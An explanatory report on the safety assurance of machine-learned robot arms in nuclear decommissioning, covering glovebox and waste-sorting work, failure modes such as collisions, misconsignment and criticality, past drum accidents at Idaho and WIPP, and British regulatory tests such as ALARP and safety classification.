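# Assurance of machine-learned robot control in nuclear decommissioning

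## What do robots do in nuclear decommissioning, and which parts of them are learned?

Nuclear decommissioning means taking a reactor, fuel plant or laboratory permanently out of service. This involves clearing out the radioactive material, dismantling the equipment, and sending the waste to storage or disposal. Robots do some of this work because radiation limits how long a person can stay near the material, and because radioactive dust keeps doing harm after a person inhales it. The usual robot is a manipulator, an arm with a gripper or tool for handling objects.

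In nearly all publicly documented working examples, a person steers the manipulator or engineers have programmed its movements in advance. Developers now want to add learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. A learned component might pick out a piece of pipe in a camera image, choose where to grip it, or steer the manipulator towards it.

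Britain has the fullest public record. It holds 4.9 million tonnes of legacy nuclear waste, according to *The robots are coming to clean up our nuclear sites*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service. Rustam Stolkin, who coordinated the EU-funded robotics project RoMaNS, expects the cleanup to take over a century and cost more than €200 billion. He also thinks robots must do at least 20% of it, though he develops robots himself.

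### The work and its hazards

A glovebox is a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material, either by hand through gloves fixed into the wall or with a robot arm. Its walls, seals and gloves form the containment, the physical barrier that keeps radioactive material from workers and the environment. BBC News' *Robotic arms could aid nuclear 'glovebox' clean-up* reported that Sellafield, a large nuclear site in Cumbria, north-west England, has about 700 gloveboxes of varying size and shape. Some are up to 60 years old and, according to Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO*, can still hold contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects. A sharp object that cuts through a glove can both injure the worker and open the containment.

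Disposing of a glovebox means cutting it up. Sellafield Ltd describes how operators in its analytical laboratories, wearing air-fed suits and respirators, disconnected a redundant glovebox, cut it into pieces, then sorted and packaged the pieces for a waste store.

Sorting matters because low-level waste (LLW) and intermediate-level waste (ILW) go to different storage and disposal routes, and the ILW route costs more. Sorting by hand is hazardous, so operators often avoid it. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for Britain's earliest nuclear sites, explains in *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* that all mixed waste currently counts as ILW or as plutonium-contaminated material. The NDA thinks robotic sorting could save hundreds of millions of pounds. According to CORDIS, some older containers hold a mixture of contamination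 levels and some have unknown contents, so people must open them remotely.

At Oldbury, a former power station in South Gloucestershire, workers sort fuel element debris, the material that once housed the nuclear fuel. They wear full protective equipment and reach over thick protective walls with gripping tools, according to Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*. Sellafield's health physics team wipes surfaces with circular paper filters hundreds of times a day to measure contamination, according to Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*.

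Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK’s most radioactive places* notes that radiation can also harm robots' electronics and that radioactive dust and mud can contaminate the robots themselves; engineers put rubber socks on a walking robot before sending it into the enclosure around the wrecked Chornobyl reactor.

The variety of the work is a major reason to use learned components. In a car factory, the same part arrives in the same place thousands of times, so engineers can program the movement once. A sorting table at Oldbury has little in common with an old glovebox at Sellafield, and two gloveboxes may differ almost as much. This variety also makes learned components hard to test, because good results on one set of objects may not carry over to the next.

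### Teleoperation, programs and supervised autonomy

In teleoperation, a person makes all the decisions and commands each movement of the robot from a distance, usually using a joystick or hand controller and camera views. The University of Birmingham's *Our technologies* describes remote cutting and grasping by joystick and closed-circuit television as extremely difficult, slow or sometimes impossible. It argues that the quantity of waste demands more automation, but acknowledges that the nuclear industry is "justifiably wary" of autonomous control.

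In supervised autonomy, the robot does the task while a person watches and can intervene. Several arrangements lie between this and teleoperation. The Birmingham group uses "semi-autonomy" to mean that a person makes the high-level decision, such as to pick up a particular pipe, and software plans and carries out the movement. In "variable autonomy", the person can switch between automatic and joystick control. In "shared control", the person and the software control the robot at the same time, so the operator might push the arm towards an object while software handles other parts of the motion.

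Any of these terms can apply to a robot whether or not part of it is learned. Engineers can build an autonomous arm entirely from hand-written rules, and they can give a person who does all the steering a screen that shows the output of a learned image classifier. "Remote" is even less informative because it describes only where the people are.

A safe state is a condition the system can enter after a fault and stay in without causing harm. Stopping is often a safe state, but an arm that stops inside a reactor vessel still has to be removed. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The place matters in decommissioning because cells differ so much from one another.

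### From camera image to motor command

Suppose a robot arm must take a bent steel pipe from a tray that also holds a rubber glove and some cable, and put it in the right waste container. A camera, often paired with a depth sensor, records the colour and distance of each point as a grid of numbers. Conventional software corrects the lens distortion and converts positions in the image into positions relative to the arm, using measurements that engineers took when they installed the camera.

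The next step is the one that developers most often hand to a learned component. An image classifier, typically a neural network (a large adjustable formula with many numerical settings, called weights), produces a score z for each label it knows. A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "pipe" scores 4, "cable" 2 and "glove" 1, the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the software reports a pipe. The shares add up to 100% whatever is on the tray. The software still gives one of the known labels to a kind of object that was not in the training data, sometimes with a high share.

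A label alone does not determine the waste category, because an ordinary photograph does not show how radioactive a pipe is. A sorting system therefore also needs radiation detectors. A hand-written rule can then combine the label with the detector reading to select a container.

Choosing a grasp means setting the gripper's position, angle and opening width. Conventional software can calculate good contact points when engineers have an exact model of the object. When there is no exact model, as with a crushed pipe, a neural network trained on successful and failed grasps can score possible grasps instead.

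Path planning is usually conventional. Six angles describe the posture of a six-jointed arm, and the planner searches for a series of postures that will take the arm from its current posture to the grasp without touching anything. It checks each posture against a three-dimensional model of the cell. If a learned component helped build that model and left out a cable, the planner may find a path through the cable and report it as clear.

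Last come the motors. Many times a second, a controller compares the angle q that each joint has with the angle q* that the plan requires, and sets the turning force τ accordingly:

τ = K₁(q* − q) + K₂(v* − v)

Here v is the joint's speed, v* is the planned speed, and K₁ and K₂ are constants that engineers choose. This is standard control engineering, and its behaviour is well understood. The controller does not check the output of earlier steps, so if the pipe's label is wrong, the arm will carry it smoothly into the wrong container.

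Some developers merge the later steps into a single learned controller that takes in the camera image and joint angles and outputs the next small movement, leaving only the motor loop as conventional software. Such a controller may cope better with an awkward object, but it may also leave no complete planned path for a person or another program to check before the arm moves.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

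Most classifiers are trained by supervised learning. People label a large set of images, and a training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. A common measure of error is −log p, where p is the share the network gave to the correct label. In the example above, the error is about 0.17 if the object is a pipe and about 2.2 if it is a cable, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. The network learns whatever features separate the labels in those images, which can include the lighting or the background.

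Reinforcement learning suits movement, where nobody can easily write down the correct action for every instant. The software tries actions and receives a numerical reward r after each one, perhaps positive for placing the object and negative for touching a wall. Training searches for a controller that makes the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Early attempts are close to random, so developers usually train in simulation; an arm that flails inside a plutonium glovebox is not acceptable. The trained controller then depends on how closely the simulation matched the real arm. It also depends on the reward. If the designers forgot to penalise dragging an object across a glove, the training gave the controller no reason to avoid it.

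Either method can produce a fixed model or a continuously learning one. A fixed model's weights do not change after training, so test results apply to the version that operators install. A continuously learning model keeps changing its weights during use. It might adapt to a new type of waste without an engineer's help, but earlier tests will have been run on a version that is no longer in use. Developers can also retrain a model offline on newly collected data and install it as a new version, which they can test before it handles radioactive material. Fixed models are still subject to drift, the gradual change in inputs, equipment or surroundings that makes earlier test results less valid.

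### Robots that follow a written program

Sellafield already routinely uses automation without machine learning. A large six-axis arm follows pre-programmed steps to unbolt empty containers, send them for filling, bolt them shut on their return and swab the outside, according to World Nuclear News' *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield robots*. The arm is hard to modify. To fit a new swabbing tool, for example, operators must take it out of service, enter in full protective clothing and repeat the test runs, often with several re-entries.

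Sellafield is also preparing a plant with 50 automated gloveboxes to repack more than 30,000 packages of plutonium material. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* gives a planned start date of 2029 and mentions no learned control. Repacking is a repetitive job in purpose-built equipment, so a hand-written program suits it well.

Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant that the 2011 tsunami wrecked, is a harder case. Around 880 tons of hazardous material, including melted fuel, remain inside, and the operator, TEPCO, has put off full-scale removal until at least 2037, according to AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams so far. *Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval at Unit 2 Reactor Building* (2025), from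 Japan's industry ministry, METI, dates the two trials that retrieved this material to 7 November 2024 and 22 April 2025.

On 2 October 2026, after four postponements, TEPCO began surveying the inside of Unit 2 with a much larger machine, a robot arm (Yomiuri Shimbun, *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始*, 2026). Its developer, IRID (2026), says the arm is about 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes. Clearing obstacles and measuring the interior should take three to four months. Yomiuri Shimbun expects a trial retrieval of a few grams within the Japanese fiscal year and Jiji Press expects it next year, which together suggest January to March 2027.

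This arm follows a movement program that engineers wrote after repeated trials on full-size mock-ups, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026). The arm passes through its entry opening with 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. An operator runs the program with a mouse while watching joint angles, speeds, camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings. A person in the remote control room steers a second, two-armed manipulator by hand to change the tools and cameras. TEPCO describes no learned component in either machine.

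The same document records a fault in July 2026, when the brake on one of the arm's joints would not release during checks. A permanent magnet holds each joint's brake on when the power is off, so the arm stays in position during a power cut. TEPCO concluded that the motor needed replacing. The arm was still outside the reactor vessel. If the arm fails inside the vessel, TEPCO plans to withdraw it and, if that proves impossible, to consider cutting it away. In tests, its engineers brought the arm back with every camera off, using only the control program and the virtual model.

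### Robots that a person steers

The best-known British example is RrOBO (Risk Reduction of Glovebox Operations), which Sellafield Ltd announced in July 2025 as the first robotic arm to work inside an active (radioactively contaminated) glovebox at the site. After months of off-site tests, engineers installed the arm in two gloveboxes and controlled it remotely through a series of precise tasks while the containment stayed intact. This is good evidence that a team can fit an arm to an old glovebox without breaching it, but not evidence about autonomous control, because people decided how the arm moved.

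In May 2026, Sellafield Ltd reported that its team had used robots and a laser earlier that year to cut up and package a whole plutonium-contaminated glovebox, and that a second was going through the process (*Sellafield pioneers safer, smarter ‘flat pack’ approach*, 2026). The company calls the method fully remote but does not say to what extent operators or software chose the cutting movements.

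The swabbing trial that Sellafield Ltd reported on 3 February 2026 used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics with an arm on its back. An operator chose the swabbing movements with a hand controller, and software translated the hand's motion into commands for the arm. The robot worked in an area containing radioactive material, but it collected blue chalk as a substitute for contamination. The tool came from RAICo, the Robotics and AI Collaboration, whose members include the NDA, Sellafield Ltd and the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

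RAICo is also a partner in the Oldbury arm trials, and its press release on adapting robots to sort radioactive debris is dated 24 June 2026. The arm copies the operator's hand movements, and the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes on an object, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants*. Here too, the operator makes the decisions, and the trials are testing whether they can sort fuel element debris with more control and from a safer distance than with the long-handled tools.

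### Software that would choose for itself

A newer RAICo system puts software between the operator and the robot arm. Salivio (2026) reported in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* that the software can alter a command before it reaches the robot, with the aim of reducing operating errors. The operator still steers the arm. Three nuclear organisations were exploring the system in September 2026.

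In Germany, developers are building a test excavator for the Asse II mine, which holds about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste. The operator will guide the tool to a spot, and software will work out the path, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Automated Retrieval System Will Recover 126,000 Barrels of Nuclear Waste*. Lifting a drum into a transport box may be automated later.

Work on learned components is at an earlier stage. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) describes a RAICo project that took the first steps towards detecting sharp objects that could damage a manipulator, using a replica that mirrored elements of RrOBO. Researchers at the University of York studied whether reinforcement learning could safely control an arm for decommissioning tasks inside contaminated gloveboxes. *A Framework for Real-Time Autonomous Robotic Sorting and Segregation of Nuclear Waste* (2025) describes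 converting Dexter, a teleoperated nuclear manipulator, into an autonomous one.

Auto-SAS (autonomous sorting and segregation) is the project closest to putting such autonomy on a nuclear site. Sensors will categorise each item of waste from Oldbury's vaults, and manipulators will grasp it and place it on the LLW or ILW route, so software would decide both where each item goes and how the manipulators move. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority does not name the algorithms in its announcement, so it is unclear how much of the system is learned. In an earlier procurement notice, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2024) called the project a stepping stone to the routine use of autonomous systems.

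Phase 1 runs from June 2025 to August 2027 and should deliver a complete system in an inactive (non-radioactive) setting. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA, 2025) awarded the contract, worth just under £5 million, to a joint venture of the engineering firms AtkinsRéalis and Createc. Tomorrow's World Today reports that testing will start around mid-2027. The demonstration on real waste at Oldbury is part of Phase 2. The NDA has not announced a date for that phase, but its four-year funding commitment would run to about mid-2029.

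## What happens when a learned robot gets it wrong?

A wrong label causes harm only if a robot moves in response to it or a person relies on it, and something fragile or dangerous is within reach. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) traced how such errors could lead to harm in a glovebox with two robot arms. The hardware was real, but the learned decision-making was hypothetical. For each decision, the team considered what would happen if the state held in the software differed from the true state of the glovebox.

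The possible harms to people were cuts, indirect radiation exposure from glovebox operations, and direct exposure if the whole system failed. This was a fairly easy case because engineers could control the lighting and pressure, and the samples had low radioactivity. A robot could do damage in more ways in an old glovebox full of sharp scrap.

### Collisions

In one of the team's examples, an arm is carrying an object and its own mounting frame is in the way. If the arm keeps going, it could damage the frame and breach the containment. A learned vision system could cause this by missing the frame or locating it a few centimetres off, because the path planner and motors would act on the error.

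Operators normally keep a radioactive glovebox at a slightly lower pressure than the room, so air flows in through a small crack. A larger hole or a torn glove can let dust out, and people in the room may inhale it within seconds. Pressure alarms and air monitors should reveal a breach of that size quickly. Workers can patch the wall and clean the room, but doctors can remove only part of the plutonium a person has inhaled.

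Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the Environment Agency studied a similar glovebox with industry in a "regulatory sandbox", where regulators discuss a proposal without having to approve it. Their *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* names the main hazards as danger to the operator and leakage into the environment, which would also create large amounts of radioactive waste. Participants wanted to know how the arm's maximum force compared with the force the glovebox could withstand. If the arm is too weak to break the wall, no perception error can make it do so.

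Gentler contact is harder to notice. An arm whose training did not penalise touching a glove might rub the same spot on every trip. The rubber could wear thin without any impact hard enough to set off an alarm.

Small position errors can cause collisions, as Long, Long and colleagues (2018) found in a simulation meant for decommissioning work. They had NASA's humanoid robot Valkyrie move a book past a stack of other books. The planner calculated collision-free paths, and the researchers then repeated the task ten times with the book and obstacles in different positions. Their results table gives collisions in 40% of runs with the left arm, 20% with the right arm, and none when the robot passed the book from one hand to the other, which kept it further from the stack. The paper's text gives 50% for the single-arm runs, however, so the exact rate is unclear. The robot's controller was not learned,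 but a learned one that relied on the same position estimates would face the same problem.

### Dropped and crushed objects

A position error can also spoil a grip. Long and colleagues ran 34 simulations in which a robot hand started from slightly different places, closed on an object and then shook it hard. Grip quality varied with the starting position, and an offset in one direction reduced it more than the same offset in another. A grip can therefore look sound when the fingers close but fail once the arm moves.

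Mulvana and colleagues consider an arm that grasps a radioactive object with the wrong gripper, which could also damage the object or spread contamination around the glovebox. The learned component might have chosen the wrong gripper because it misidentified the object.

If the containment holds, nobody is exposed straight away. The risk is to people who change a glove, replace a filter or repair the arm, perhaps weeks later. Cleaning can remove much of the contamination, but a broken container may leave powder in places that neither the arm nor a gloved hand can reach.

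A camera should detect a dropped pipe, but it may miss a crushed packet that leaks a little powder behind the gripper. Participants in the sandbox suggested watching for side effects, such as more dust or waste than expected, which could reveal a fault that no single image shows.

### Cutting or opening the wrong item

If the classifier labels an aerosol can as a short piece of pipe and the robot clamps it and starts to cut, the can may burst at once and throw fragments at the gloves and windows. Its propellant may also catch fire. Anyone beside the glovebox is immediately at risk, and no safety system can reverse the release of gas. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States open old waste drums partly to remove forbidden items such as aerosol cans, according to the trade publication Weapons Complex Monitor.

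The danger from reactive material can be harder to notice because the material may not react while the robot is handling it. On the afternoon of 11 April 2018, workers at Idaho repackaged a drum of old sludge containing depleted uranium metal. They mixed the sludge with other waste and divided the mixture among four new drums, which they left in an airlock for collection the next day. About eight hours later, the lid blew off the first drum, and the other three lids blew off during the night.

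According to the Department of Energy (2019), the uranium had oxidised on contact with air, and the resulting heat drove a second reaction in which beryllium carbide and water produced methane. The site's contractor, Fluor Idaho, found that the gas pressure had exceeded the 25 pounds per square inch (about 1.7 bar) needed to eject a lid. The methane did not ignite. If gas does ignite inside a drum, the pressure rises rapidly and the drum may release radioactive material. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) was still examining this hazard at Idaho in 2023.

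The Department of Energy's *Investigation into Cause of April 11 Drum Event at INL Site Concludes* (2018) reports no injuries and no release to the environment. The building was empty when the first lid came off, and Idaho Cleanup Project Core's *Formal Cause Analysis for the ARP V (WMF-1617) Drum Event* (2018) credits "fortunate timing" with limiting the harm. Firefighters found one drum open and smoking, with its exterior at 190°F (88°C) and getting hotter. They tried to put out the hot spots, moved the drum and left at 12.05 a.m. People nearby heard another drum burst 19 minutes later.

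The air monitors had given no warning of contamination in the airlock. The investigators noted that, without the fire alarm, staff could have walked in the next day unaware of the contamination.

The Idaho event did not involve a learned robot. The investigators blamed managers for failing to understand and control waste with missing records, and for letting the safety culture weaken under pressure to meet deadlines. But a sorting robot would perform many of the same physical steps, and a camera cannot reliably recognise reactive metal inside sludge. If the robot's designers relied on the same incomplete records, they too would misunderstand the waste.

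Such events are rare. Nearly 400,000 drums had passed through Idaho's retrieval and processing work since 1984, according to *Investigation and Recovery Following the Drum Event at INL's ARP-V Facility*. Those drums held many kinds of waste, so dividing four by 400,000 would not give the risk for any particular drum. The figures do suggest that dangerous combinations might seldom appear even in a very large set of training data.

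### Waste on the wrong route

A robot can cause misconsignment, where waste is sent down a route that is not permitted to take it, even when its arm moves normally. If the classifier misses an item that does not belong in low-level waste (LLW), the arm places the item in the LLW container and someone closes the lid. The container's record is then wrong, and everyone who handles the container afterwards may rely on that record.

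A learned robot can missort waste in either direction. Routing low-level waste (LLW) as intermediate-level waste (ILW) wastes money and storage space but usually creates little danger. Routing ILW as LLW may expose drivers, store workers and disposal staff to more radiation than their procedures allow for. If the item could react with other waste packed with it, the danger extends to anyone near the container, possibly years later.

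A second radiation measurement or a manual check of a sample could reveal the error while the container is still at the site. Once the container is stored under others, correcting the error means moving those too, and opening it exposes more people to radiation. A fixed classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar objects. If it misclassifies one type of valve, every container filled since the classifier was installed may need checking.

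Radiation measurement alone would not catch every misconsignment, since a drum can have acceptable radioactivity but unacceptable chemistry. This happened at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, where the United States buries plutonium-contaminated defence waste in salt about 655 metres underground. One drum held nitrate salts mixed with a wheat-based cat litter that workers had added to absorb liquid. On 14 February 2014, the contents reacted and the drum burst inside the repository. The Department of Energy (2015) reports that an independent technical team traced the release to this drum and found its contents chemically incompatible.

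The heat raised the pressure until the lid gave way, and the ejected material started a fire in the disposal room. The Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) says that some of the radioactive dust went through a ventilation exhaust duct directly into the environment. Twenty-one people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitors found traces of plutonium and americium off site. The accident board judged the above-ground release preventable.

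People packed the drum, and no learned robot was involved here either, but the accident does show how much one wrongly packed container can cost. *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Recovery Demonstrates Cost and Schedule Requirements Needed* (2016), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives a recovery estimate of $242 million, later raised to $244 million. Delays to the restart added $61.6 million in running costs. These sums also cover recovery from an unrelated truck fire nine days earlier, so in one respect they overstate the cost of the drum.

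In another respect they understate it, because they leave out the new permanent ventilation system. That system cost $485 million, or about $770 million with a new shaft, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *New WIPP ventilation system, utility shaft ended up costing about $770M* (2026). Some of that money went to improvements and to overruns with other causes, so the drum does not account for all of it.

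The site's capacity stayed reduced long after the fire. To filter the contaminated air, operators had to cut the underground airflow from 425,000 to 60,000 cubic feet a minute, which severely limited how many people could work there. Disposal resumed in January 2017, almost three years after the accident. The site received up to 36 shipments a week before the accident, but only eight to ten in 2017 and 14 by 2022, according to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Contractor Oversight at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2025). The site also permanently lost some disposal space, and the Department of Energy is building two new underground panels to replace it.

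### Criticality

Some nuclear material carries a further hazard: moving it can start a nuclear chain reaction. When a plutonium-239 or uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and those neutrons may split other nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. If N₀ nuclei split in the first generation, then after n generations the number is

Nₙ = N₀kⁿ

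Criticality is the point where k reaches 1 and the reaction sustains itself. Over 1,000 generations, which can pass in well under a second, the number of neutrons falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value if k is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. The formula ignores a small share of neutrons that emerge late, which slows the growth when k is only just above 1.

The value of k depends on the material's shape as well as its amount. Neutrons escape more easily from a thin layer than from a compact lump, so pushing the same material together raises k. Adding a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down, can also raise k. Moderators are usually rich in hydrogen, such as water, oil or plastic. Slow neutrons are more likely to split the material's nuclei, so wet material can become critical in a smaller quantity than dry material.

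If a learned classifier mistakes a can of plutonium powder for an empty one, software that adds up the plutonium in a container will get the wrong total. A controller trained to pack tightly would tend to produce compact arrangements, which let fewer neutrons escape. The arm might also crush an object into a denser shape or leak oil onto it. Participants in the regulators' sandbox asked whether a robot would be strong enough to change the material's form and whether it could introduce a moderator, but the report does not answer either question.

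Much low-level waste contains too little fissile material for a criticality accident. Where there is enough, an accident leaves almost no time to react. The burst of neutrons and gamma rays passes through gloves and ordinary glovebox walls, and anyone close by may receive a fatal dose before the alarm sounds. The alarm mainly helps people further away escape before a second burst. Operators may be able to separate the material afterwards, but this does not reduce the dose people have already received.

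### A robot that nobody can recover

A learned controller can also fail by getting the robot stuck. It might fold the arm around a pipe that was missing from the training simulation, or pull a cable tight around a corner. Operators would probably know within seconds, because the arm would stop responding as expected, and at first nobody need be exposed to radiation. The harm comes later if people have to enter a radioactive area to free the robot, or if it blocks the only way in.

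In February 2017, TEPCO sent a small tracked robot into the containment vessel of Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi, the reactor it is now surveying with a 22-metre arm. Debris jammed one of the tracks before the robot reached its target, and TEPCO cut the cable and left the robot behind. A person had been steering it, so this was not a failure of learned control, but TEPCO still lost the rest of the survey and had another contaminated object to clean up.

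A learned robot could get stuck even if its safety system worked as designed. Stopping may not be safe when the gripper is holding a leaking container or a half-cut pipe. ONR and the Environment Agency record that participants asked whether the robotic glovebox had any safe state. They also asked how to decontaminate and dispose of the robot, since even a robot that operators recover may become radioactive waste.

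### The harm of working by hand

Keeping people at the glovebox also carries risks. Only a glove separates workers' hands from the material. If something sharp cuts through, plutonium can enter the blood from the wound and settle in the bones and liver, where it stays for decades. Prompt treatment can remove some of it. British law limits a worker's dose to 20 millisieverts a year for the whole body and 500 for the hands, but these limits do not show what doses glovebox workers actually receive.

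Mulvana and colleagues add that training operators is slow and expensive, and that demand for them often exceeds supply. The resulting backlog increases the risk of fatigue and mistakes. It also leaves radioactive material in ageing gloveboxes and containers for longer. The paper gives no injury rates, doses or waiting times, so it cannot show how much harm a learned robot would prevent.

Even with those figures, comparing a learned robot only with manual work would overstate its benefits. Teleoperation already takes people's hands out of the glovebox, as the RrOBO trials at Sellafield showed. A fairer comparison is with a robot that a person steers or engineers program in advance. A learned robot might work faster, avoid operator fatigue and handle objects that are awkward to grasp by joystick, but it would also add failures that the simpler robot does not have. In their glovebox study,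 Mulvana and colleagues found many autonomous functions that pre-programmed behaviour could easily replace, and warned that AI could make an otherwise robust system less safe.

Accident records cannot yet settle the comparison. Neither the official investigations at Idaho and WIPP nor the Fukushima case describes an accident caused by a manipulator under learned control, but three cases are too few to show that none has been reported. Even a clean record would be weak evidence of safety, because people or hand-written programs control nearly all the robots known to have handled radioactive material.

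## What do nuclear regulators require before such a robot is used?

Britain's nuclear law mostly sets goals. There is no list of approved algorithms for nuclear robots, and no accuracy score that a learned robot must reach. The company that holds the site licence (the licensee) must keep people and the environment safe and show how its chosen method does so. ONR judges the result for safety and security, and in England the Environment Agency judges it for radioactive waste and discharges. A licensee remains legally accountable even if it buys its robot and software from a supplier, as ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) points out.

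### ALARP and the best available techniques

The main legal test is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A licensee must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British courts have read the test this way since a 1949 case about a collapse in a coal mine. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if its burden only slightly outweighs its benefit. A licensee cannot use ALARP to justify an activity whose risk is intolerable to begin with.

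For an old glovebox, the licensee would first consider gloved hands, an arm that a person steers, an arm that follows a written program, and an arm with a learned controller. It would then estimate the risks of each in normal running and after a fault. According to ONR, the comparison should cover the whole life of the system and may include related risks at other plants. If a faster robot would empty a corroding container years earlier, the licensee can count that in the robot's favour.

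A licensee has to justify choosing a learned robot arm over a simpler one. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard expects difficulty for any licensee that proposes AI where conventional software can do the job reliably. Adelard also thinks a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to be enough if the AI brings significant new hazards. Even a component whose every possible output is harmless needs a positive case for using it, because a random number generator with the same output limits would be just as harmless.

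The environmental counterpart of ALARP is the duty to use the best available techniques (BAT), meaning the most advanced methods that are affordable and suited to the waste and discharges, taking account of comparable methods that others have recently used successfully. The standard rises as technology improves. Learned sorting robots have few successful precedents today, but if the Oldbury project works on real waste, other sites may have to explain why they aren't using something similar. ALARP and BAT can also conflict. For example, washing down a robot arm before maintenance lowers the technician's dose but creates contaminated water.

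### Matching equipment to consequences

To decide how dependable each piece of equipment must be, a licensee first identifies the safety functions, meaning what must or must not happen for people to stay safe. Examples are keeping dust inside the glovebox and stopping the arm before it hits a window. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance its inspectors use, set out three categories of safety function. The category depends mainly on the consequences of the function failing, and also on how often the plant would need it. The licensee then assigns a matching class to the equipment that performs the function.

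| Category | Role of the function in nuclear safety | Class of the main equipment | Typical chance of failure each time it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principal | 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| B | Significant | 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| C | Any other contribution | 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

Equipment that only backs up the main equipment can have a lower class. Equipment in a higher class must meet stricter requirements for design, manufacture, testing and maintenance.

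Suppose a learned controller moves a robot arm beside a glovebox window. If the controller is the only thing preventing the arm from breaking the window, it performs a safety function and has to meet the standard for that function's safety class. If the licensee fits a separate device that keeps the arm's force below what the window can withstand, the device has to meet that standard instead, and the controller is one possible cause of the excessive force the device guards against. The licensee still has to show that no fault in the controller can disable the device, which is hard if the two share a camera, a computer or a power supply.

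Adelard expects almost every safety case for AI in a nuclear plant to depend on the system around the AI, because the standard tests for safety software do not suit a learned component.

### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a two-part justification for a computer-based safety system. The first part, production excellence, means showing that the developers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the finished system. The second, independent confidence-building, means a thorough examination of the finished system by people who did not develop it. This matters because a careful team can still misunderstand its own specification.

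Both parts work well for a simple force limiter. Engineers can write the requirement as "cut the power if the force exceeds 100 newtons" and point to the line of code that does it. An independent team can then test the limiter at 99, 100 and 101 newtons. If it behaves correctly at those values, and the code contains no other branches, the team has good reason to expect it to behave correctly at 60 or 140.

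Production excellence is hard to show for a learned controller because the requirement is vaguer ("do not damage the gloves") and no line of code corresponds to it. The training data and the reward determine the controller's behaviour. Several new international standards cover AI, but Adelard warns that good practice may go out of date quickly and that following it may achieve less than it does for ordinary software. Each stage of a conventional project catches mistakes from the one before, but engineers usually cannot trace a mistake in a learned component to its cause, and retraining to correct one error may introduce others elsewhere.

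The independent examination has a similar weakness, because a tester cannot safely assume how the robot will behave between test cases. An arm might avoid a glove in two positions but hit it in a position halfway between them. Adelard concludes that a learned component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest uses.

A report by ONR and the Environment Agency notes that a robot with many hours of industrial service might be able to use that record as evidence of production excellence, if the licensee makes only a modest reliability claim. The record would be better evidence for the arm's motors than for its learned software. The same report advises users who move an AI system to a new operation to presume that its old training data is inadequate unless they can show otherwise. For example, ten thousand hours in a brightly lit factory would be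 little evidence of how well a vision system works through a scratched glovebox window.

### The advice to assume that the learned component fails

That report came from the regulatory sandbox on a robotic glovebox, in which regulators, site operators and AI specialists worked through a hypothetical safety and environmental case. They considered two roles for AI. In the first, a person steered the robot's arms and the AI applied force through the hand controls to prevent collisions. In the second, the AI carried out the task while a person supervised remotely.

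The participants did not think the AI component could be given a reliability figure, and they feared that trying would encourage the wrong behaviour. They considered rigorous testing essential but doubted it would be enough to support such a figure. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade for safety equipment, had also failed.

They advised assuming that the AI component will fail, and so setting its probability of failure to 1 in the calculation, wherever failure could have significant consequences. This assumption would hold until someone finds an acceptable way to measure the uncertainty.

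This advice has some influence, although it is not a formal regulatory position. When the report came out in November 2023, Jake Surman of the Environment Agency said the project would contribute to the agency's future regulation of AI (ONR, *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*, 2023). A licensee that ignored the advice would probably have to explain why.

### Is the assumption too cautious?

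The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an arm makes N moves a year near a fragile window, the learned controller makes a dangerous error in a share p of them, and a separate force limiter fails in a share d of the cases where it is needed. If the two fail independently, the expected number of broken windows a year is

F = N × p × d

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 moves a year, its controller errs once in 100 moves, and its limiter fails once in 1,000 demands. F is then 0.01 broken windows a year, or one a century. If the controller is assumed to err on every move (p = 1), F rises to one a year. Bringing it back to one a century would require a limiter that fails only once in 100,000 demands, which is the most demanding end of Class 1.

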